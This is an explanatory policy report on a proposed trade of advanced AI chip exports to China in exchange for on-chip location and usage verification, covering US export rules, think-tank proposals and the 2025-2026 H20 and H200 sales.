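# Selling AI chips to rival states in exchange for on-chip verification

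## The chips, the export rules and the parties

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models. A chips-for-verification trade would loosen that restriction for buyers who accept on-chip verification, meaning features in a chip's hardware, firmware or software that let an outside party check where the chip is, who holds it or what it is doing. The idea could apply to any rival state, but nearly all the evidence concerns China. The US government has already approved some sales of two Nvidia chips there, the H20 in 2025 and the H200 from around the start of 2026, on condition that it receives a payment.

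### What the chips do

An AI accelerator multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, doing thousands of calculations at once. This suits AI because a model consists mostly of tables of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. During training, a developer feeds the model huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights after each pass. During inference, the everyday running of a finished model, the weights stay fixed and the chip uses them to produce an answer one small piece of text at a time.

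Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that a chip's two most important properties are processing performance, the number of calculations it completes per second, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves on and off it. Training needs a great deal of both. Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each new piece of text and often sits idle waiting for them.

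Training a leading model takes far more computing power than one chip can provide, so developers connect tens of thousands of chips into a cluster and split the work among them. In June 2025 the Colossus cluster of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 200,000 Nvidia Hopper chips and 30,000 from the newer Blackwell generation. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, by McGuire's figures. Inference also takes many chips because every user's question occupies some of them, so a company with more chips can serve more people or let a model work longer on each problem.

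A buyer can compensate for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposes large sales, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that a Chinese lab using H200s could match an American training cluster built on Blackwells at roughly 50 percent extra cost. The estimate assumes that both sides calculate with 8-bit numbers. Blackwells can also use less precise 4-bit numbers, and the gap widens if developers learn to train that way. Even so, an export policy that limits the quality of each chip but not the quantity sold will miss much of what it is meant to control.

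The table below compares the three chips at the centre of the dispute. The third column gives total processing performance (TPP), the score US regulators use. TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, so the H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368.

| Chip | Processing performance (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Release |
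|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | Announced November 2023, sold from 2024 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 2024 |
| Blackwell B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 2025 |

Most of these figures come from the Institute for Progress; the H20's bandwidth is from Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. The H20 has 15 percent of the H200's processing performance but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth, which makes it poor for training large models and good for running them. Nvidia deliberately designed it this way, as American rules at the time measured processing but not memory.

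### How the export rules work

Congress gave the president power over exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, lists the controlled goods, specifies which destinations require an export licence, and rules on applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act covers the first export, any re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country, and it binds foreigners as well as Americans. BIS also claims authority over some goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment. Without that authority, the controls would do little to restrict Nvidia's chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC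 makes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put advanced AI chips on the list for China on October 7, 2022. It explained more fully in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on such chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. The first was processing performance equal to a TPP of 4,800. The second, set out in ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was a data transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. This second threshold was aimed at clusters, since chips that exchange data slowly are harder to combine.

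Nvidia responded to the export rules by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted A100 and H100 with the connection between chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used H800s to train the language model that surprised policymakers in Washington in early 2025.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the link. It kept the processing threshold and added a measure called performance density, which is the TPP divided by the area of the chip. The law firm Wiley explains in its client alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* that the new measure is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match one restricted chip. A chip now fell under the main control if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600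 and its density at least 5.92. BIS also created a lower tier for chips just below those thresholds. According to Export Compliance Daily, that tier covers chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, as well as denser chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more.

The H20 followed within weeks, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. In April 2025, instead of setting a new threshold, BIS wrote to Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 and anything of similar performance. Such letters let the agency control a product without publishing a rule.

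Whether a chip that needs a licence can be sold depends largely on the standard BIS uses to review the application. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Some trade lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, although BIS said in 2023 that approvals remain possible. Under *case-by-case review*, BIS and the other agencies that review licences weigh each sale on its facts, with no presumption either way.

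The H200 moved from the first standard to the second on January 15, 2026, when BIS published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The new standard applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, but the Blackwell B200 meets neither. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. The presumption of denial still applies to re-exports from third countries, transfers within China and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

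To qualify, an exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, and that the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each batch before it leaves the country. The laboratory can confirm what the chips are but has no control over where they go afterwards.

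### Why verification entered the debate

The export rules are weakest after a chip has been sold. The think tank CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, argued in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that neither exporters nor Commerce officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after its sale. It described a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. BIS has had trouble checking even licensed users inside China. With on-chip verification, the chip itself would supply some of the missing evidence. For instance, it could answer a signal from a server at a known place, and the time it takes to reply would show roughly how far away it can be.

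In its October 2023 rule, BIS asked for proposals for "hardware-based technical solutions" that could limit the training of large models with dangerous capabilities, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the controls. The chips-for-verification trade extends that idea to a rival state.

### What each party wants

**The White House** has changed its policy on selling chips to China. In *Back to the Future*, the research firm Rhodium Group calls the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place", which meant holding China at a fixed level of chip while American computing power pulled ahead. The second Trump administration has leaned toward what Rhodium calls a "sliding scale", which permits better chips as China's own improve. It hopes to keep Chinese developers on American technology and deny customers to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Commerce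 Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack". But in late 2025 President Trump declined to let Nvidia sell China a cut-down Blackwell. The administration also uses chips as a bargaining tool. Lutnick suggested in July 2025 that the H20 approval was given in return for access to Chinese rare earth magnets, which contradicted what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate a few weeks earlier.

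**BIS** follows the White House and is not an independent regulator. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) notes reports that BIS held back new controls during the 2025 tariff talks. BIS's 2026 announcement easing its rules on H200 sales quoted the agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

**Congress** wrote the underlying law and is more suspicious of sales than the administration is. Members of both parties have backed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require chipmakers to verify that each exported chip remains where its licence permits. The bill could therefore require verification without loosening the controls in return. By mid-2025, amendments were shifting the bill from built-in tracking toward physical audits, which David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, preferred.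 Smuggling has kept Congress's attention on the issue, and on December 3, 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips reaching China illegally, as ABC News reported in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

**Nvidia and AMD**, the two American companies that sell such chips to Chinese customers, want the market back. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire. Much like the administration, it argues publicly that a ban gives Huawei a large home market with no competition. Nvidia also has an interest in protecting CUDA, the software most AI developers write for, which makes switching to another company's chips slow and costly.

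**The Chinese government** wants computing power too, but it does not want to depend on the United States for it. Within weeks of the H20 approval, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip's security. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that officials have since urged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and have planned a cap on imports. McGuire thinks the refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Rhodium takes the push for self-reliance at face value and doubts that any American offer can reverse it. If McGuire is right, China could accept a good deal of verification in return for the right chip at the right price, but if Rhodium is right, it would probably not accept much.

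**Chinese buyers** such as ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba are short of chips, and Huawei cannot fill the gap. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei had made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, its output would have come to about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Nvidia's chips are also more reliable, and the buyers' engineers already know the software. When McGuire wrote in December 2025, American rules let these companies rent restricted chips through foreign cloud services but not own them. Most would probably buy the chips if they were free to, but Chinese regulators have already barred purchases of the H20 and another reduced Nvidia chip. Under a chips-for-verification trade, the machines that an outsider could check would sit in these companies' data centres, but Beijing would decide whether to let the machines in.

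## What is traded for what

CNAS argued in 2024 that American export controls treat ordinary companies and dangerous ones alike because officials lose track of AI chips after a sale. A chips-for-verification trade is meant to allow some of the sales that these controls block. The buyer gains computing power, and the seller learns where the chips are or what they are doing.

### The terms of the bargain

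The selling state agrees to allow chip exports it would otherwise block. BIS could approve one customer's licence, relax the standard by which it reviews a whole class of applications, or take a chip model off the control list. This concession is worth something to Chinese companies only if they want the chip and cannot already buy it freely. It is also hard to undo, since the chips stay in the buyer's data centre for years whatever happens to the agreement.

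The buyer may accept anything from an occasional location check to a remote off-switch. *Part III: International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes verification from enforcement. Under verification alone, owners can run whatever they like, but a government or other body can ask them to prove what they did. Under enforcement, the chip blocks certain uses. The restrictions may bind all owners equally, or one party may have the power to restrict or shut down a particular owner's chips. A Chinese company might tolerate a chip that reports its location but reject one that an American official could turn off. The trade requires only verification, though most of the proposals add some enforcement.

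In most proposals, the chipmaker, BIS or both do the checking. If Nvidia did this, it would learn things about its Chinese customers that it might have to pass on to the US government. An international body could do it instead, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie think a government can enforce its own export controls with a mechanism that other countries do not trust, although trust would help sales. For an agreement between states, they expect the parties to examine an existing design together or build a new one.

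A check can detect a probable violation but cannot stop it, so the seller needs a way to respond, such as blocking further sales or imposing sanctions. The terms also have to treat a chip's failure to report as a violation, or a buyer could escape them by disconnecting its chips. The threat to stop selling weakens as the buyer's stock grows and as its own country's chips improve. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a more direct remedy, an operating licence. This is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time, and the chip stops working without it. The issuer could refuse to renew the key if the owner had obtained the chip illegally or refused a required check.

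The proposals are least specific about how long the terms last. A sale is permanent, but the checks continue only while the owner cooperates. An operating licence sets a term of sorts because its key expires. It also lets the seller change the conditions after delivery, which CNAS counts as an advantage because a software update could apply new export rules to chips already abroad. A buyer would see it differently, since the conditions it accepted at purchase might later change. A complete offer would need to state how long the buyer must keep cooperating with the checks and whether the seller may add new demands.

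### Similar arrangements

The Chip Security Act, the anti-smuggling bill before Congress, would use much the same technology without offering chip sales in return. A data centre in Malaysia might have to show that its Nvidia chips were still there, but China would gain no right to buy anything. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise assesses location verification as a way to enforce the existing controls. Such a mandate would fund the development of features that a later trade could use, but it would also make them standard on every exported chip, so accepting them would be less of a concession.

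Selling a weaker chip is another way to permit some sales while limiting the risk, and Nvidia's A800 and H800 are the standard examples. The seller limits what the chip can do before it leaves the factory and does not need to monitor it afterwards, so the method's effectiveness depends on that limit. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes BIS's assessment that the chips Nvidia sold China after the 2022 rules gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

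The US government's share of revenue from permitted sales brings in money but no information about the chips. Lutnick described the H20 approval as an exchange of chips for rare earths. Under such a deal, China can withhold rare-earth magnets if the US breaks its promise, but neither side gets information about the other's data centres.

The H200 licences come closer to trading chips for verification, because the exporter must make promises about the buyer's conduct, including that the buyer will screen remote users. But the licences provide no way to check these promises through the chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the requirements as difficult to audit and enforce after export.

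A chips-for-verification trade would cover only the chips in the deal, much less than an arms-control treaty would. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that an agreement to limit dangerous AI development has to cover every place with enough computing power to violate it. Inspectors would have to monitor known facilities, track new chips from the factory, and find the chips that a party has hidden. The trade would not cover Huawei's chips, smuggled Nvidia chips, or the chips China bought earlier. It also would not cover chips in the United States unless the US agreed to checks on them.

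### Proposals to reward verifiable chips

The official starting point is an October 2023 request by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for hardware features that might exempt chips from Export Control Classification Numbers (ECCNs) 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips and the computers containing them. BIS gave the example of a product with up to 256 AI accelerators that communicate quickly with one another, but whose connection to anything outside carries no more than 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would authenticate one another with cryptographic signatures, using keys held in tamper-proof hardware. A customer could train small and medium-sized models on such a set but could not usefully join hundreds of sets into a cluster to train a very large model.

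*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, borrows BIS's wording for its subtitle and examines two designs. One is a "fixed set" of the kind BIS had described. The other is offline licensing, under which each licence lets a chip do a limited amount of work before it needs a new one. An exemption from the two ECCNs would apply to the chip, whoever bought it, so it would cover sales to China and the other destinations those entries restrict unless BIS wrote in an exception. But BIS and RAND were mainly asking how to build such a chip, and neither set out a bargain with Beijing.

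*Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS paper from January 2024, gave an early version of the trade and said explicitly that it could include China. It recommended that the Commerce Department offer chip companies "advance export market commitments". These were modeled on advance market commitments, contracts in which a government guarantees a market for a product, such as a vaccine, before anyone has developed it. The government would promise access to foreign markets if companies built certain security features into their controlled chips. It could promise to leave new countries out of the controls, to restrict particular users instead of whole countries, or to relax the presumption of denial for "lower-risk customers in China". CNAS liked the idea partly because it would fund the research without public money.

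CNAS described a bargain between Washington and the chip companies. Nvidia would do the engineering in exchange for market access, and its Chinese customers would learn the terms when they came to buy. The scheme would not require negotiating with the Chinese government, which makes it easier to start but leaves Beijing free to reject the chips.

CNAS also wanted China to come late in the process. It warned that existing security features generally do not defend against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and said the government should therefore first pay outsiders to find the flaws. Licences would then depend on both the destination and the chip's security, and the features would be used in steadily more hostile conditions as they proved reliable. An early version could be a firmware update for chips already bound for places with a high risk of smuggling. CNAS estimated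 that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a weaker version that could be deployed sooner, with offline licensing run entirely in firmware. Chips could support it within a year if they already had a few common security features, as Nvidia's H100 appeared to. The design might let companies sell to customers whom the export rules otherwise exclude, which would include Chinese buyers, but it would be vulnerable to physical attack. That weakness matters much more in China than in a country whose government helps American inspectors.

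For that reason, some later proposals limit the offer to third countries. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress makes the most detailed case for this in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). He starts from a gap in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 to control chip sales to most of the world. A company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 H100-class chips, worth about $42.5 million, each year without a licence. A smuggler could set up a new company for a few thousand dollars and claim the same allowance.

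Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 chips in the countries where he considered smuggling most likely, and keeping it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certification. To qualify, a chip would have to either let the exporter and BIS confirm regularly, perhaps monthly, that it had not moved to a forbidden destination, or sharply reduce its own performance for prohibited uses, especially if someone moved it. The protection would have to resist tampering or reveal it, and defeating it would have to be costly for each chip. The manufacturer would have to prove all this to BIS and report any successful attack, and BIS could revoke the certificate.

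Burga cites a similar trade in BIS's 2016 rule on sensitive data, which lifted the normal export restrictions if companies encrypted the data to a high standard. The large American cloud providers now advertise that they comply. The comparison is slightly too favourable to the chip proposal, because a company that encrypts its own data wants the protection to work, whereas the owner of a smuggled chip wants the verification to fail. A closer precedent is BIS's programme for approved foreign data centres, which made access conditional on showing that chips had stayed in the right country.

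Burga rules out using his scheme to sell to China or Russia because a determined government might defeat any of these features. His reasoning also depends on the controls only becoming tighter, so that if the security fails, the United States is no worse off than under the old limit of 1,700. With China, the United States would be starting from a refusal to sell, so if the features failed, China would have gained chips it would not otherwise have had. Evidence that verification works well enough for Malaysia therefore does little to show that it works well enough for China.

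The Trump administration scrapped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, so there was no longer a rule for Burga's amendment to change. BIS later considered making the quantity of chips the main test. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, Bloomberg and other outlets reported in March 2026 on a draft that would have sorted buyers by how much computing power they wanted. The first tier would reportedly have covered buyers who wanted fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. BIS withdrew the draft before issuing it.

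*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests that on-chip features could make controls less likely to spread to more places. The features could let users in countries that are "neither adversaries nor close allies" keep access to AI chips that they might otherwise lose.

Aarne and Petrie's paper is the broadest of these proposals. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned it as part of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG is a second processor that sits beside the AI chip in a protective enclosure and can prove or restrict what the chip does. Its rules can be changed later. Aarne and Petrie expect that checking claims about chips in untrusted countries could be one of its earliest uses in governance. Their example is again third countries, where the United States restricts sales because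 it fears that China will get the chips. They do not propose selling to China, although China would matter greatly to the wider international agreements they discuss.

Checking alone cannot prevent all misuse. The owners most likely to misuse chips are also the least likely to care about sanctions, and a government could secretly move some of its chips to a hidden data centre and deny knowing where they went. Operating licences would help if the loss were discovered, because the issuer could let the missing chips' keys expire. But no chip can reliably detect a malicious purpose, because the same computation can find a software flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

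Of these proposals, only CNAS's sets out terms for sales to China, and it limits them to lower-risk customers after a period of testing. No comparably detailed plan exists for the full trade, in which Chinese companies would openly receive better chips because those chips were verifiable.

### Are chips worth bargaining with?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) questions whether chips should be so central to policy. It argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both misjudged where AI is going by treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or trade. Demand is so strong that smugglers will always find a way around the controls. Developers increasingly improve their models with better algorithms and designs, as DeepSeek did, so they need less computing power. And countries will gain from AI by using it widely, for which smaller models on ordinary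 hardware are often enough. Chatham House recommends keeping export controls but adding other measures, including limits on who can use powerful models through the cloud.

If this is right, Beijing would have less reason to accept verification in exchange for the chips, but Washington would also lose less by selling them.

The best reply is that better algorithms help everyone, and help those with the most chips at least as much. Suppose a new method doubles what a lab can get from each chip. A lab with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times the effective computing power, and can use the gain to train a larger model or run more experiments. Aarne and Petrie make this argument in defence of controls on computing power, and conclude that those with more of it will very probably stay ahead. DeepSeek is weak evidence against this, since it trained its best-known model on Nvidia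 H800s. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and so a better chance of building leading models.

Chatham House's other two points are weaker objections to the trade than they first appear. Widespread smuggling is a reason to want chips whose location can be verified, though it also gives Chinese buyers another source of them. Using AI widely takes many chips too.

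Chatham House's argument is stronger for any particular dangerous ability, such as help with designing a weapon. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls as algorithms improve, so a limit that keeps it out of reach today may not do so in a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten find the same problem in proposed AI treaties. As the necessary computing power shrinks, inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden facilities before their other safeguards failed. An American government that wants to stay ahead of China therefore has something valuable to sell, but one that wants to keep a specific ability out of Chinese hands would get protection that weakens over time, and would do well to put a review date in the terms.

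The trade also depends on the rival state wanting the chips. In September 2026 Lutnick said that China had not accepted President Trump's offer of advanced chips, so there was no need to relax the controls any further (IANS, *China ignored US chip offer, says Lutnick*, 2026). Trump had not even asked for on-chip verification in return.

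## The H20 and H200 sales, 2025 to 2026

The terms that the Trump administration has made public for H20 and H200 sales to China do not include on-chip verification. These sales are still the closest thing to a trial of a chips-for-verification trade, because they show what the US government has charged for access to chips and how many China took.

### The H20 in 2025

Chinese companies could buy the H20 without an American licence until April 2025, when BIS sent Nvidia a letter requiring one. Nvidia told investors on April 15 that the government was worried about the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Location checks might have eased that worry, but the government announced no conditions, technical or otherwise, under which it would grant a licence. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for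 chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy.

The block lasted three months. In July the administration "quietly reversed its policy", Becher writes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Lutnick linked this approval to rare earth magnets.

In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's equivalent, the MI308, to China, and the government then granted the licences. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had talked him down. The two sides disclosed bargaining only over the percentage.

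Few companies bought the chips. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in November 2025 that H20 sales in the previous quarter were about $50 million, roughly 1 percent of the sales Nvidia had made in the weeks before the April block. She blamed geopolitics and growing competition inside China. Washington had set a price for allowing the sales, but by then Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying.

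### The Busan summit and the H200

Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. Trump had suggested that he might discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's best chip at the time, but he told reporters afterwards that it had not come up. He said China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips and the US government would act as a kind of referee. The two leaders agreed to a truce on other controls. China postponed new restrictions on rare earths, and the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

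On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25 percent. He said he had told Xi, who responded positively. The H200 has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, so this was a much larger concession than the one in July. The decision followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which describes the result as a special licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated. Neither government has said what, if anything, Xi gave in return.

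The January 2026 rule put the announcement into effect by moving the H200 to case-by-case review, and the 25 percent became a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the government collected the tariff by having each chip pass through the United States on its way to China.

That detour would have been a convenient time to record each chip's identity or load software that reports its location, but the US government used it only to collect the tariff and have samples tested.

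### Licences and first deliveries

BIS seems to have been eager to approve the sales. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to speed up H200 licences, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any.

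By mid-July it had added a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE and two other firms, allowing them to buy advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ZTE is hard to take on trust because it pleaded guilty in 2017 to breaking American export law by sending equipment to Iran.

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that deliveries had started but that there had been "minimal exports" so far. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports that this description covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Kessler said his department had given Congress a list of the H200 applications and their status. The list is confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many licences BIS refused or what conditions it attached to the rest.

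At the same hearing, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, asked Kessler about guidance from May 31 which, as Huizenga read it, let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that any company without a licence for its chips should report the violation itself. But a company that had smuggled its chips would have little reason to do so.

Deliveries to big buyers began in August, and each needed approval from both the United States and China. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that China approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case. Most of the chips the United States had licensed for each company had to stay outside mainland China. The published American terms include no on-chip check that this limit is followed.

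After its August results, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). In its quarterly filing, the company blamed Chinese restrictions for its failure to sell all the H200s its licences covered, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge on the H200 in the first half of its financial year.

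### Xi's visit to Washington, September 2026

Senate Democrats used Xi's state visit to Washington in late September to accuse Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", in the words of their leader, Chuck Schumer. The White House answered that its export controls were the most rigorous in modern history, and it blamed the Biden administration for letting critical technologies flow overseas (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

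Schumer's charge covers more than the H200. Washington also held back on blacklisting Chinese companies while the two governments were talking, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. As of July, the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the Entity List, its main export blacklist, since the previous October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. It had also held off on listing the AI lab DeepSeek, the memory chip maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. Two people familiar with the matter said the administration was trying to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. If they are right, Washington was giving up some of its controls in exchange for calmer relations.

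Schumer said Trump was handing China the technology to win the AI race, while Lutnick said the same month that China had not taken up the offer. The figures available at the time supported Lutnick's account. H200 sales in China had made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 26, and the company had said that the licences were attracting little interest, though this soon changed.

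### How many chips China received

No one has published a full count of H200s licensed or shipped. The partial figures measure different things, and some are hard to reconcile.

| Date or period | Reported figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | About 10 companies, no deliveries | Approved buyers | AsiaOne |
| To July 14, 2026 | "Very few" | Chips shipped to the mainland and Hong Kong | Quaggin |
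| August 2026 | Up to 100,000 each | Chips licensed for ByteDance and for Tencent | James |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion | Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China | Reuters |
| Early November 2026 | About 10,000 each | H200s obtained by several large internet companies | Reuters |
| Early November 2026 | About 600,000 | H200s stored in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to the mainland | Reuters |

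The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips. The $2.4 billion shows that sales rose sharply after the summer, in a quarter for which Nvidia had forecast none. If an H200 sold for around $30,000, the money would have bought about 80,000 chips, or fewer if some of it went on complete servers. That fits fairly well with several companies receiving 10,000 chips each.

At the same price, the 600,000 chips estimated to be in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Either most of them were still unsold or the estimate is too high. If Kessler's testimony was accurate, they must also have arrived after mid-July, because his count included Hong Kong.

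If the estimate is roughly right, the stock is three times the number of Hopper chips that xAI's Colossus cluster had in June 2025. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the export that required a licence has already happened. Beijing's import restrictions were keeping the chips in Hong Kong. If Beijing lifts those restrictions, the chips could move into mainland data centres without Nvidia shipping any more.

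### Nvidia stops shipping

The sales ended during a crisis at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned in mid-November 2026 after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed. Kress took over as interim chief executive. Megaspeed is a Singapore company under US investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and US intelligence officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang has since testified that he gave her no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

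On November 17 Kress told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and that its forecast included no such sales. She did not give a reason or say whether the decision was permanent. The August forecast had also been zero, and $2.4 billion of sales had followed, so the new forecast alone would have meant little, but her statement that shipments had stopped was new.

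Nvidia's decision to stop selling H200 chips to China has at least two plausible explanations. Nvidia announced it a day after the US government issued a new rule on foreign data centres, and on the same day that the company set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Harvey Jones, the board's chair, spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace", as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported. This suggests that the board wanted to reduce its political risk while Congress was investigating. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop, since hundreds of thousands of chips were apparently stuck in Hong Kong and it would have gained little by sending more.

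The US government has not announced an order to stop the sales, and its approvals were still in place when Kress spoke. Nvidia therefore halted sales that Washington was willing to allow. A Chinese buyer planning a data centre around the H200 would have lost its supply even though the US licence had not changed.

### Whether the halt survived Huang's return

Huang was away for 11 days. On November 22 Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would bring Huang back, and the next day the board voted unanimously to do so (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Days earlier the chair had said that the board "does not intend" to reinstate him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation into whether it had complied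 with the export controls.

Nvidia said it had consulted senior US officials and was confident that Huang's return posed no national security risk. The company kept the new board committee and began looking for a chief compliance officer. Its announcement did not mention China sales.

By December 4 Nvidia had not said that it would resume H200 shipments or end them permanently, so the halt appears to be still in place. Huang clearly wants to sell to China. In remarks for a closed-door interview with House members on December 1, he again argued against a complete ban, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had "practically zero" of the Chinese market, down from 95 percent three or four years earlier. His statement is weak evidence about the halt, because he said much the same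 in October 2025, before any H200 sales.

The Senate hearing on December 3 focused on smuggling. Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had not knowingly sold restricted chips to anyone who was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

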